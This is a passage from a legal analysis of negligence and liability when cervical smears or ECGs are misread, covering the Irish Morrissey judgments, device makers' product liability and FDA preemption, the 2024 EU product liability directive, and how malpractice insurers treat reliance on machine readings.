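Mr Justice Cross gave judgment in the High Court in May 2019, using the three questions from the Kent case. *In pursuit of absolute confidence* (Reilly, 2020) reports that he had no doubt the 2009 slide contained atypical gland cells, and that he held a reasonably competent screener should have seen them. The experts had disagreed sharply. Michael McKenna, a pathologist from Northern Ireland who testified for the Morrisseys, called a large, very dark group of cells a "red flag" (The Irish Times, *Screening expert tells court cervical smear slide had ‘red flag’ cells*). Quest's expert, Robert Marshall Austin, thought a competent screener could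 have called the slide negative (Irish Examiner, *Competent screener could have interpreted smear taken from Ruth Morrisey as negative*).

The 2012 slide also contained abnormal cells, but Cross found them not easy to distinguish from the normal cells around them. A screener taking reasonable care could have missed them, so Medlab was not negligent. Medlab had reviewed the slide itself and found the original result incorrect, but that did not make the misreading negligent.

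Cross held Medlab negligent on a different point, its failure to check whether the sample was adequate. Before reporting a smear as negative, the screener has to check that the sample contains enough cells to judge. McKenna put the requirement at 5,000 cells, in evidence reported in The Irish Times' *Cervical screening expert tells of 'missed opportunity'*. According to *CervicalCheck* (Timoney, 2019), a lawyer's summary of the judgment, Medlab's review had described the sample as "scanty". Cross found that with a proper check the laboratory would probably have reported the sample as inadequate, and Morrissey would have had another test within one to three months.

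A skipped check is often easier to prove than a careless misreading because the patient only needs to show that the laboratory left out a required step that would probably have led to another test, not that the abnormal cells were recognizable. In this case, Cross held both laboratories liable because each one's failure had caused the patient's injuries, although only Quest had misread a slide negligently. He awarded the couple about €2.15 million, and a further €10,000 against the HSE for not telling her about the reviews.

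### What the Supreme Court said about the standard

Cross had said that screeners should not report a slide as negative without "absolute confidence" that it was. Some doctors took this to mean that every missed abnormality would now be negligent, and they predicted serious consequences for screening. The HSE and the laboratories appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which gave its main ruling in March 2020.

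Chief Justice Clarke said that the ordinary Irish test for professional negligence still applied. Under this test, from *Dunne v National Maternity Hospital*, a defendant is negligent if they made a mistake that no professional of the same kind would have made while taking ordinary care. To apply it, a judge needs to know how competent screeners are supposed to work. According to Irish Legal News' *HSE and labs' appeal dismissed in Ruth Morrissey cervical smear case*, the witnesses all agreed that any doubt about whether a slide is normal must prevent a clear result. "Absolute confidence" was therefore the profession's own working rule. Hough (2020), in a law firm's account of the ruling, emphasizes the Chief Justice's point that courts have no role in imposing such a standard.

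Clarke cited the 2012 slide to show that Cross had not treated every error as negligent. Competent screeners can disagree even about whether a slide leaves room for doubt. In the United Kingdom, whose screening programme is highly regarded, reviewers disagree with the original reading in a significant proportion of cases where the woman later developed cancer.

Some professionals still objected to the wording. Cliona Murphy, who chaired the Institute of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, told Reilly that talk of an "all-clear" perpetuates a "myth of medical certainty". Marie Culliton, speaking for Ireland's laboratory scientists, agreed that a screener with any doubts would not report a smear as negative, but she did not equate "no doubt" with "absolute confidence". Clarke dismissed similar objections from the defence witnesses as "quibbling", though a milder phrase would probably have caused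 less alarm.

The Court of Appeal said that the Bolam test generally applied to the screeners' use of skill and judgment, but not to findings of fact. The British Association for Cytopathology's *Guidance notes for medico-legal review of cytology material* (2023), which advises expert witnesses, still goes too far in stating that the courts have not applied Bolam to screeners and have used a test of "absolute certainty" instead. An expert who followed it literally might hold a screener to a stricter standard than the judges did.

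The rule does not automatically extend to other kinds of report. Ireland's State Claims Agency, which handles claims against public bodies, told Reilly that the required level of confidence is specific to cervical smears. A patient whose ECG was misread would need cardiologists to testify that their profession forbids a "normal" report if there is any doubt. Many would probably refuse, since ECGs often show small changes of uncertain meaning.

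### Why the health service was also liable

Cross had held the HSE vicariously liable for the laboratories' negligence. The Supreme Court disagreed, but held that the HSE owed a non-delegable duty to the women who used CervicalCheck because it had taken responsibility for the programme by adopting and promoting it. The HSE therefore remained liable even though contractors did the screening. Clarke called this a "potentially developing area", so it is unclear how far Irish courts will extend the duty to other contracted-out services.

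The main benefit of the HSE's duty to patients is that they can recover damages from the public health service for a mistake made by an independent company, possibly overseas. In the American cases described earlier, the laboratory usually paid for the negligence of its own employee. An Irish patient still has to prove that someone at the laboratory was negligent. If a careful screener could have missed the cells and the laboratory did everything else properly, the HSE's duty does not help her.

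In July 2020, a few days after Morrissey died, the Supreme Court of Ireland reduced the award against all three defendants by €575,000 in *Morrissey v Health Service Executive* (2020). Medlab had successfully challenged the damages for services that Morrissey would have provided to her family if she had lived longer. The government had already paid the couple the full original sum. The court did not decide how the HSE and the laboratories should finally share the cost, because that was not in dispute before it.

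By March 2020 the State Claims Agency was managing 165 claims over alleged misreporting of cervical cancer, 25 of them from relatives for psychological injury. Settlements add little to the law. For example, a 54-year-old woman with terminal cancer settled with the HSE and Quest in 2025 over five smears taken between 2011 and 2018 (The Irish Times, *Woman (54) with terminal cervical cancer settles case over smear tests*, 2025). Neither defendant admitted liability, and because the case settled, no judge decided whether a careful screener could have misread any of the smears.

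### Did an imager choose the fields in 2009?

A machine probably did not choose what the screeners looked at, though the evidence leaves some doubt. Timoney writes that the laboratories prepared samples with the "Thin Prep Image System", which sounds like the imager described earlier. But ThinPrep is also the name of a method for making slides from cells in liquid, and Timoney is describing that step. Her summary does not mention a machine making that choice for the screeners.

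The best evidence of how the 2009 slide was screened is the testimony of Ronald Kennedy, Quest's former head of quality assurance, reported in The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck knew smear slides were sent to Wyoming lab, court told*. He said the report on the slide carried the initials of two cytotechnologists, which indicated "full manual screening". But he was a witness for a defendant, and Quest did not call either cytotechnologist to confirm this. Full manual screening also doesn't rule out the use of an imager, since a cytotechnologist may have screened the whole slide after seeing something abnormal in the fields the imager selected.

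If Kennedy was right, it makes little difference whether a machine was involved. Two people were responsible for the entire slide, so Quest could not have blamed an imager for failing to show them the abnormal cells. The case is good authority on how to judge a human reading of a smear, but it does not decide how to judge one when a machine directs the reader to the wrong fields.

### The trouble with knowing the outcome

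A screener reads a smear as one of many, most of them normal. An expert witness usually reads it at a lawyer's request, and often knows that the woman has cancer. Many pathologists argue that this makes the expert's opinion unfair. Someone who expects to find abnormal cells will search harder and be quicker to see a slightly odd cell as dangerous. The Irish Times reported that McKenna told the Irish court he knew, before testing Morrissey's 2012 slide, that it would be inadequate. He may have been right about the slide, but this is the kind of expectation that worries the defence.

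The usual remedy is a blinded review. One or more readers examine the disputed slide among other slides, without the patient's history. This tests whether they notice the abnormality under conditions closer to those of ordinary screening.

In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, the Georgia case, the trial judge excluded the patient's expert, Dr Rosenthal, who had examined the slides knowing about the cancer. The federal appeal court reversed this in 2014 and held that she could testify without a blinded review. It reasoned that possible hindsight bias affects how much weight an expert's opinion deserves, which a jury can judge after hearing the expert cross-examined. LabCorp's own experts could look at the same cells and explain why they disagreed. The court was also reluctant to let professional guidelines on blinded review decide who could testify, because the organizations that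 wrote them represented people who might be sued.

Austin, who later testified for Quest in Ireland, pointed out in CAP Today that the court did not call blinded review a bad method. He works mainly for the defence, but said he had always insisted on a blinded review before testifying for a patient. He said other experts avoid it because it takes extra time and effort.

The appeal court's answer works best when the dispute is over what the slide showed. Knowing that a woman has cancer doesn't change which cells are on her slide, and others can check any cells an expert points to. The answer works less well when the dispute is over whether a careful screener could have missed abnormal cells. Once an expert has shown jurors the cells, perhaps in an enlarged photograph, they may find it hard to imagine anyone overlooking them, and cross-examination won't easily change that.

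Blinded reviews have weaknesses too. The Irish Times' *No abnormality on Ruth Morrissey's smear slide, court told* describes one that Medlab used in the Morrissey case. Coleen Stowe, an American cytotechnologist, received a box of 12 slides and read Morrissey's 2012 slide as negative and adequate. Her negative reading fits Cross's finding that a careful screener could have missed the abnormal cells, but he did not accept that the sample was adequate.

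Stowe knew that the slides came from an Irish law firm, but not which side it represented. A reader who knows this has good reason to suspect that something is wrong with at least one slide, and is likely to look harder than usual. So if a blinded reader misses the abnormality, that probably helps the laboratory's case more than finding it would help the patient's.

One reader is also too few. Suppose 30% of careful screeners would miss a particular abnormality. A single blinded reader would still find it 70% of the time, which would make the original screener look careless. If ten such readers examined the slide independently, the chance that all ten would find it would be less than 3%. A larger panel would be much better evidence, but it would cost more and might be hard to assemble. The British Association for Cytopathology warns that some legal cases cannot proceed because too few people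 are able or willing to review the slides.

Even a good panel would leave the judge to decide whether the miss was careless. If two out of ten readers missed the cells, the laboratory would argue that careful people can miss them, and the patient would argue that those two were careless as well. National detection rates don't settle the question either, because the 5 to 15% of abnormal smears that screeners miss include both careless and unavoidable mistakes.

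English judges, like the American court, have been willing to hear imperfect evidence. In the Kent case, one of the women's experts had asked screeners at his own laboratory to examine the slides, an exercise he admitted had several deficiencies. Peppitt allowed the evidence but thought it of "fringe relevance", and the Court of Appeal agreed that it was admissible and that it gave the women some support. Peppitt was equally cautious about evidence that helped the defence. A laboratory in Birmingham had re-examined Cannon's slide in 1996 and called it negative, but he gave this little weight because he did not know how carefully the laboratory had looked.

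Marks on the slide can undermine a blinded review. Screeners often put coloured dots beside cells they want someone else to check, and the British Association for Cytopathology tells reviewers to record any they find. A dot may lead the reviewer to the disputed cells. It may also show that somebody noticed those cells at the original screening, which would make it very hard to argue that they were easy to miss.

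### What a stored machine reading could add

None of these decisions depended on a stored machine reading, so its likely effect has to be inferred from the judges' reasoning about human readers. The closest is *Peters*, the Ohio case in which an expert ran the slide through an imager years later, but the judge did not decide whether the expert was right.

A stored image of the whole slide would help most in establishing what was on it. The image would show the cells before the stain faded, and experts for both sides could examine it without handling the glass. If a sharp image showed normal-looking cells, the laboratory could use it to answer an expert who saw something worse on the old slide.

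The fields the imager selected are more relevant to whether a careful screener could have missed the abnormal cells. A laboratory may argue that there were only a few of them among thousands of normal ones, but that argument is much weaker if the imager showed them to the cytotechnologist in one of 22 fields. The cells may still have looked almost normal. Medlab successfully defended its reading of the 2012 slide by arguing that the abnormal cells were hard to distinguish, and displaying them would not necessarily have made them easier to recognize.

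A 22-field imager selects 22 fields on healthy slides too, so its selection of a field does not mean that it has found anything wrong. A patient would therefore have a weak argument that the selection alone should have raised a doubt that ruled out calling the slide negative. The argument would be stronger against a reader who overruled a device that had labelled a cell or heart tracing as abnormal. That reader would need a reason for having no doubt, and could give one more easily if the device often raised false alarms.

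Like a correct ECG printout, an original machine reading that identified the abnormality helps the patient rebut the argument that it is obvious only in hindsight. If the machine found nothing, the laboratory will argue that even a computer missed the cells. This is weaker evidence that the miss was unavoidable than a careful person's miss would be, because software can fail on something that most trained readers would recognize.

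Peppitt reminded himself to ignore any advances in screening practice since the smears were taken. On that approach, a new machine reading of a slide from 2009 could help to show what was on it, but not what a screener should have noticed at the time. Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues were still comparing machine-selected fields with manual reading in a Manchester trial that recruited women until February 2009, and they described a manual search of the whole slide as the standard method. A laboratory that used the manual method then could fairly object to a comparison with today's software.

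A party who relies on a later scan should also expect questions about how it was done. One judge gave little weight to the Birmingham re-examination because he knew nothing about the conditions in which it was done. For a scan, he would probably want to know the software version, the machine's settings and the state of the slide.

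## Can the loss be passed to the device maker or the hospital?

An American doctor or laboratory that signed a wrong report can seldom pass the whole loss to the device's maker. The maker can usually point to instructions to check the result, and federal law bars many claims over the design of the ThinPrep imager. A hospital is easier to hold liable, since it often employs the reader and decides which software to run. The closest American rulings on makers' liability concern other medical software, so they apply to ECG programs and imagers only by analogy.

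### What makes a device defective

In a product liability claim, the patient must show that the device was defective, that the defect existed when the device left the maker, and that it caused the injury. A manufacturing defect may affect only one imager, such as one with a badly aligned camera, while a design defect affects every unit of the model. Some states, such as Virginia, also require proof that the maker was negligent.

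According to *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024), most states expect the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable. One wrong reading does not prove this. A program that reports a heart attack on weaker evidence will miss fewer heart attacks but raise more false alarms, so an expert has to explain how a different design would have caught this patient's heart attack without making the program worse overall. If the hospital kept the digital recording, the expert could run it through a rival program. A correct reading would help the patient's case, though the rival program may miss heart attacks that the first one catches.

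The expert may not need to understand the code. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), Michelle Skounakis's weight loss had stalled after almost six months of treatment. Her doctor, Melissa Sotillo, followed a computer program from the company Dr. G's and prescribed Cytomel, a thyroid drug. Skounakis had also received phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant. She died of a blocked coronary artery within 15 days. Her husband sued Sotillo and Dr. G's for negligence, and his expert, a cardiologist, blamed the company for recommending two drugs whose combined dangers were well known.

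The trial court excluded the cardiologist's opinion of the program because he was not a software expert, and the case then failed, but the appeal judges revived it. The cardiologist was criticizing the drugs the program recommended, which he could do without knowing how the software worked. Since Sotillo's prescriptions had followed the program, the cardiologist could also blame both defendants for the death. The judges sent the case back for trial without deciding whether anyone had been negligent, and their unpublished opinion sets no precedent.

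By the same reasoning, a cardiologist could testify that "normal ECG" was the wrong statement for a particular tracing, but that would prove less than similar testimony did against Dr. G's. Recommending a dangerous pair of drugs is itself the fault, whereas an ECG program applies general rules to each tracing, and one wrong reading does not settle whether those rules were reasonable.

### A careless signature may not save the maker

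Makers often argue that the user's mistake was the real cause of the injury. That argument failed, at least before trial, in the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), where a surgeon approved an order without noticing what it contained.

Michael Taylor, aged 25, had his gall bladder removed at a Virginia hospital in April 2016. Because he had sleep apnea, the surgeon, Alexandria Booth, wanted continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. She chose "once" from a menu in Cerner's ordering software, unaware that this moved the start to 10 a.m. the next day. The entry screen still showed 4:34 p.m., when she entered the order. The real start time appeared only in a list of 30 orders that ran over several screens and that she could approve all at once. Staff also missed a routine check due at about 9 a.m. Booth found Taylor unresponsive at about 10:30, and he was left with brain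 damage.

The hospital and Booth's employer settled. The trial judge ruled for Cerner, but the appeal court voted two to one to send the claim against Cerner back for trial. It held that a jury could find that the misleading display and the group approval fell below industry standards for usable software. The hospital had chosen the 10 a.m. start to suit its pharmacy, but it could not change the display. Under Virginia law an injury can have more than one cause, so Taylor's grandmother, who brought the claim, did not have to rule out other people's mistakes as causes.

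Boranian (2022), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, noted that nobody seems to have disputed that the software was a product. Other courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to something intangible. This is less of a problem for an ECG machine or imager because the software comes inside a physical device.

A cardiologist who signs ECG readings only as a formality is in a somewhat similar position to Booth. If a hospital's ECG system allowed the cardiologist to approve a batch of readings without opening the tracings, a patient could argue that the maker should have expected some users to do so. That might be easier to prove than a flaw in the diagnostic rules, because an expert could point to the exact feature that was unsafe. However, the *Lowe* opinion is unpublished and does not bind later courts. The comparison is also limited because Booth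 was misled by a false start time, whereas a cardiologist who skips the tracing has ignored the main evidence.

### Instructions to over-read

Makers usually describe an ECG program's diagnosis as an aid for a physician to review. The maker can then argue that the program is reasonably safe when someone qualified also reads the tracing. The instruction to review the diagnosis is also evidence against a doctor who didn't read the tracing.

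Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduces a 2023 Alabama ruling in which a similar division of work helped the maker. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". Its report listed his heart ultrasound as normal, although nobody had interpreted the images. A nurse practitioner then told him in effect that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

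HeartWise's license left final decisions about patient care to the clinic. The judges held that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and diagnosing patients, and HeartWise for entering the data correctly and using accurate criteria. Sampson's widow had not accused the company of failing at either task, so she lost her negligence claim against it. Her fraud claim survived because there was evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's website when he chose the clinic. A maker therefore risks liability if it promises more in its advertising than in its instructions.

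The claim against the doctors also survived, but only because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it. Mello and Guha wrongly suggest that it survived because of the argument that the doctors should have questioned the software's result. The judges did not consider that argument.

A patient may instead claim that the maker gave too little warning. In most states, the learned intermediary rule lets the maker of a medical product meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient. An ECG maker therefore need not tell patients that its program misses some heart attacks, but it must warn doctors adequately. If it knew that the program often mistook extra heartbeats for atrial flutter, a general instruction to review every reading might not be enough. The patient would usually still have to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor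 did, which is difficult if the doctor admits knowing that ECG programs make such mistakes.

The rule is harder to apply to smears, because the cytotechnologist who uses the imager is not a doctor and a pathologist may never see the slide. The maker would probably argue that it had warned the pathologist who set the laboratory's procedures. The rule is also no defense to a claim of defective design, and many courts will not accept a warning in place of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used.

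### How federal approval can block a claim

Federal law can end a claim against a maker before a jury considers whether the device was defective. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, a state may not impose requirements on a medical device that differ from federal requirements or add to them. State requirements include duties that courts enforce by awarding damages. Whether federal law bars a claim depends largely on how the device reached the market.

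Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The FDA examines evidence that the particular device is safe and effective, and the maker needs the agency's permission for later changes that affect safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter with premarket approval burst inside a patient. The US Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claims that the catheter's design and labeling were unsafe.

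The ThinPrep Imaging System has premarket approval. Innolitics lists it as a Class III device, the highest risk class, under the same approval number as the US government record *ThinPrep Imaging System (15420045500921)* in AccessGUDID. Its rival, the BD FocalPoint GS, also has premarket approval, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves New Imaging System to Enhance Cervical Cancer Detection* (2008). So does a later ThinPrep model, whose approval its maker, Hologic, announced in *FDA Approval of ThinPrep® Integrated Imager Expands Automated Imaging for Pap Testing* (2018).

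Suppose a woman's abnormal cells lay outside the 22 fields and she argued that the imager should have selected more. Her expert could criticize the test the maker used to choose the number. Two cytotechnologists read 208 slides with different numbers of fields, and the maker settled on 20, then added two more from another algorithm. One of the cytotechnologists missed 2 abnormal cases with 20 fields but 5 with 25. Extra fields should not make a reader miss more, so the test was probably too small to identify the best number.

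But the FDA had that study and a statement that the imager might fail to select the most important fields when it approved the device. A verdict that 22 fields were too few would require a different device from the one the FDA approved, so *Riegel* would almost certainly bar the claim. If the laboratory had done nothing wrong, the woman might have nobody to sue.

Some claims survive premarket approval. A patient can bring what lawyers call a parallel claim if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. An imager built out of specification or running software the FDA had not approved could support such a claim. beudamed's *P020002 S002*, a reposted FDA record, shows that the agency approved changes to the imager's software and labeling in April 2006, so a patient's lawyer would want to compare such records with the version the laboratory was using. Courts disagree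 about whether to allow claims that a maker failed to report known problems to the FDA or broke a promise that went beyond the approved label. A claim that the maker deceived the FDA to obtain approval generally fails under a 2001 Supreme Court decision, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee*.

Preemption does not excuse a laboratory's own carelessness. The ThinPrep imager came with a limit of 200 slides in 24 hours, and beudamed's *P020002 S005* records that in 2010 the FDA approved new labeling on how to calculate workload. A patient could not easily sue the maker over the earlier labeling, but she could still argue that her laboratory had made its staff work too fast.

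ECG machines and their software usually reach the market by 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. FDA regulations put the ordinary electrocardiograph in Class II, a lower risk class than the imager's. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed design claims over a pacemaker lead with 510(k) clearance. The FDA had compared the lead with older products but had not required any particular design.

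Mello and Guha write that preemption protects certain devices that the FDA has "cleared". That word normally refers to the 510(k) route, so an ECG maker could wrongly conclude that 510(k) clearance alone protects it. A claim over a 510(k) device may still fail if it conflicts with a specific federal rule for that type of device. Not every ECG product took the same route, so a lawyer also has to check the record for the exact model.

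The FDA authorized Hologic's Genius system through De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The agency examines the device itself, as it does for premarket approval, but puts it in a lower class and sets controls for devices of that kind. Hologic could argue that those controls are specific enough to preempt a patient's claim. The patient would reply that the controls leave the maker free to choose a safer design. Courts have had few chances to decide this, so the newest imager may be easier to challenge than the one it replaces.

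### What 51 rulings can show

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, including some from outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups.

| Use of the software | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managing care or resources | *Lowe v. Cerner* | An order for monitoring started too late. |
| Helping clinicians decide about care | *Sampson v. HeartWise* | A screening report listed a heart test as normal. |
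| Running a medical device | *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic* | Someone made a mistake while reprogramming a pump, and the patient received a fatal dose of morphine. |

An ECG program belongs partly to the second group and partly to the third, because it advises a doctor but is usually built into a machine. That affects whom a patient would sue. In the second group, patients tended to sue the doctor for relying on the advice, the developer for designing the software badly, or both. In the third, patients also sued hospitals over how they had installed or maintained the device.

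Claims against makers often failed because patients could show that the software erred but could not identify the design flaw behind the error. Mello and Guha also found that courts did not seem to distinguish AI from older software. A ruling about a machine-learning program might therefore influence a case over an ECG program with fixed rules, even though fixed rules are much easier for an expert to inspect.

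The review cannot show how often patients win, because settlements and most jury verdicts leave no written decision to study. The sample is also small. If the 51 decisions were split equally among three groups, each would have 17. If patients had won 5 of the 17 in one group, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 56%, even if those cases were a random sample. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024), the journal article behind the brief, calls the signals from the case law "somewhat faint". The review is better evidence of which arguments the parties use than of how likely they are to win.

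### The hospital's own mistakes

A hospital is vicariously liable for the negligence of a reader it employs. Many American hospitals do not employ the cardiologists who read their ECGs, but a patient may still have a claim against the hospital if it presented the cardiologist as part of its staff. The hospital can also be negligent in how it buys, sets up and maintains its equipment.

In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, which Mello and Guha discuss, the plaintiffs claimed that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice. This can help plaintiffs because many states place special restrictions on malpractice claims, such as requiring an expert's sworn statement at the start or limiting damages.

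An ECG patient might similarly accuse a hospital of running an outdated program. If the digital recording survived, an expert could test causation fairly easily by running it through both the old version and the update. If both printed "normal", the delay in updating made no difference. If only the update detected the heart attack, the patient would still have to show that a careful hospital would have installed it by then. A hospital may have good reasons to test an update before using it on patients, but it would struggle more to justify ignoring a maker's warning that the old version missed heart attacks.

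Poor hospital procedures may be easier to prove than a fault in the software. Even if the software worked perfectly, a hospital could be negligent for letting untrained staff misplace the electrodes, or for having no system to send a cardiologist's correction to the emergency department.

Suing the hospital as though it had sold a defective product may add little to a malpractice claim. In 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court allowed product and warranty claims against a health care provider but applied the standard of care from the state's malpractice law to all of them.

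### Dividing the loss

When several defendants are at fault, a jury often assigns each a percentage. Some states then make each defendant pay only its own share. Others can make one defendant pay the whole loss, and that defendant may then seek contribution from the rest.

The way a state divides liability matters most when one of those at fault is immune. Suppose a patient has lost $1 million, and a jury would put 70% of the blame on the laboratory and 30% on an imager maker that preemption protects. If the state lets the jury assign a share to the maker and limits the laboratory to its own share, the patient receives $700,000. If the laboratory is liable for everything, it pays her the full $1 million and probably cannot recover $300,000 from the maker, because contribution usually depends on the maker being liable to the patient.

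A contract can shift the loss again through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to reimburse the other for certain claims. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in the software's output and hospitals for errors in how they deploy or use it. They think hospitals can get such terms because many AI companies are competing for their business. They also advise hospitals to ask how the developer tested the software and to consider requiring the developer to carry a minimum amount of insurance.

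An indemnity clause can also shift the loss from the maker to the hospital. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker for any claim involving a missed over-read, and a patient wins against the maker, the hospital will end up paying. Even the division that Mello and Guha recommend could lead to a dispute over an ECG, because a false "normal" that a doctor signed without looking at the tracing is both a software error and a misuse of the software. The contract should cover that case expressly.

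A confirming physician who works independently may not be a party to the contract between the hospital and the device maker, and may never have seen it. If the contract indemnifies only "the customer", it might not protect that physician. A physician who personally agrees to indemnify someone else should check whether malpractice insurance covers that promise.

### Europe's new rules

European Union law gives patients a stronger claim against the makers of newer devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853, adopted in 2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It treats software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or over the internet.

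The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong reading would not automatically make the product defective. The maker of an ECG device could argue that the public is entitled to expect safety only from the program and the physician's over-read together.

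But a warning cannot make a defective product safe under the directive. Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use a product, including an operator's mistakes from lack of concentration. A patient could argue that a formal sign-off by a busy doctor is just as foreseeable. The directive's introductory text adds that courts should consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, has failed to do so. That fits an imager meant to find abnormal cells.

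If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused harm, the court should presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely. Examples of such complexity include innovative medical devices and machine learning. If a maker fails to disclose evidence when required, the court presumes that its product was defective.

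If a program is defective, a doctor's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, though national law may let the maker recover part of that compensation from the doctor. A contract cannot limit the patient's claim either, so a clause leaving all medical decisions to the clinic would not excuse the maker of a defective product.

Hospitals have some new risks too. A hospital that develops an ECG program for its own use can count as a manufacturer. If it buys a program and fails to install a safety update, the maker may avoid liability for harm caused by the missing update. But the directive does not cover services as such, so a woman in Ruth Morrissey's position would still have to prove that the laboratory was negligent, unless a defective device had contributed to the error.

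The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An ECG machine sold before then stays under the 1985 rules, although a software update that substantially changes it can make it count as a new product. The right to claim normally expires after 10 years, or 25 if the injury is slow to emerge, which may help some women whose cancer appears long after a negative smear.

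National governments had to change their own laws by the same date (LexBlog, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Many were slow to do so, according to *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 progress report by the law firm Faegre Drinker. A patient in a country that misses the deadline may have trouble using the new rules against a private company, because a directive generally binds companies only through national law.

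### A maker that accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, an American company, has said that it voluntarily accepts liability for the readings of its software, LumineticsCore. The software, formerly called IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In 2018 the FDA authorized it to give a result without an eye specialist examining the photographs. Staff at a primary care clinic take the pictures, and the software recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in 12 months.

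An ECG maker that is sued can argue that the doctor should have caught the error. That argument would be weak for Digital Diagnostics, because clinics use its system so that their doctors do not have to interpret the photographs. Accepting liability also makes the product easier to sell to clinics. The risk is more manageable than it would be for an ECG maker, because the system looks for one disease and rejects photographs that are too poor to assess, while an ECG program may have to recognize dozens of conditions.

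The company's promise probably covers less than it seems to. In the trial that supported the system's authorization, the system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease, so it missed roughly one in eight. The company can hardly have meant to compensate every patient the system missed, and a patient would presumably still have to prove negligence or a defect.

FocalPoint shows that a machine can work without an over-read even when its maker has made no such promise. If it set aside a smear containing cancer as needing no review, no cytotechnologist was to blame. Premarket approval might have protected the maker as well.

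A clinic that wants to rely on a maker's acceptance of liability should have it written into the purchase contract. The contract should also state who pays if staff use the system on an unsuitable patient, or if the software recommends a specialist and nobody makes the appointment.

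## How do malpractice insurers treat reliance on a machine reading?

Malpractice insurance pays a doctor's legal costs, and any damages up to a fixed limit, when a patient makes a claim over the doctor's professional work. Insurers usually treat a wrong signed report as the doctor's own error, even if the mistake began in an ECG machine or an imager. In 2025 and 2026 some insurers moved to exclude AI from general business policies, but there is little sign of the same change in physicians' malpractice cover.

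### What the policy covers

The standard policy form of TDC Group, parent of the physicians' insurer The Doctors Company, covers damages an insured doctor legally owes if the claim directly results from a "Professional Services Incident". A 2008 form from State Volunteer Mutual Insurance Company covers professional liability resulting from a "medical incident". Neither clause depends on what caused the doctor's mistake. If a cardiologist signs a report that repeats a false "normal ECG", the patient's complaint is that the cardiologist read the tracing carelessly, and reading tracings is professional work. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), lawyers who represent policyholders, argue similarly that AI is just another cause of loss under a general business policy, so the insurer must cover losses from AI unless the policy specifically excludes them.

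Patients also have a practical reason to blame the doctor who signed the reading, because a claim against the machine's maker may fail if they can't prove a defect or if the claim is preempted. A malpractice insurer that pays can usually take over any right the doctor has to recover a share from the maker, but it faces the same obstacles.

A pathologist may need cover for other people's mistakes. HPSO, which insures health professionals, covers a medical incident by the policyholder or by "someone for whose professional services you are legally responsible". A pathologist who employs a cytotechnologist would want such a clause. Curi, an American insurer, covers a practice's ordinary employees, but it covers a doctor's work as medical director of an outside organization only if it adds an endorsement (an amendment to the policy). If a patient claims that a pathologist set slide targets so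 high that cytotechnologists had to rush, a policy for the pathologist's own practice might not cover the claim, because it concerns how the pathologist ran the laboratory.

Timing is also a problem with smears, because a cancer may appear years after the report. TDC Group's form covers only incidents that take place entirely on or after a "retroactive date" and before the cover ends. Such policies generally also require the patient to claim while the cover is running. Curi offers retiring doctors an extended reporting period, often called a tail, for claims that arrive later. The tail is free for those who meet Curi's conditions on age and length of membership. A pathologist who retired without a tail could face a claim over an old smear with no insurer to pay for the defense.

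### The doctor who signs without looking

An insurer might try to avoid paying when a physician signed a machine reading without checking it. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that even if a policy has no AI exclusion, an insurer may argue that a professional who relied on unverified AI output never provided a "professional service". Crawford's example is a lawyer who submits citations that an AI invented. Against a cardiologist, the insurer would argue that clicking "confirm" without opening the tracing was not a professional service.

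The cardiologist has a good argument for coverage, because the hospital had assigned the tracing for a professional reading and the cardiologist did that job badly. HPSO's form expressly covers omissions as well as acts. Doctors buy malpractice insurance to protect themselves against claims of carelessness, so a court would probably be reluctant to let an insurer refuse payment on the ground that the doctor had been very careless.

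Medical Protection is a British membership organization that helps doctors facing claims. According to its *New policy* (2025), it will assist with a matter involving AI only if the system is not fully autonomous and a human remains the decision maker. It defines AI broadly enough to include most ECG programs, even those with fixed rules, and considers a system fully autonomous if the clinician does not keep oversight or the final decision. A cardiologist who signs without looking keeps the final decision but exercises no oversight, so Medical Protection could argue that the exclusion applies. The cardiologist would reply that a machine that cannot issue a final report without a signature is not autonomous.

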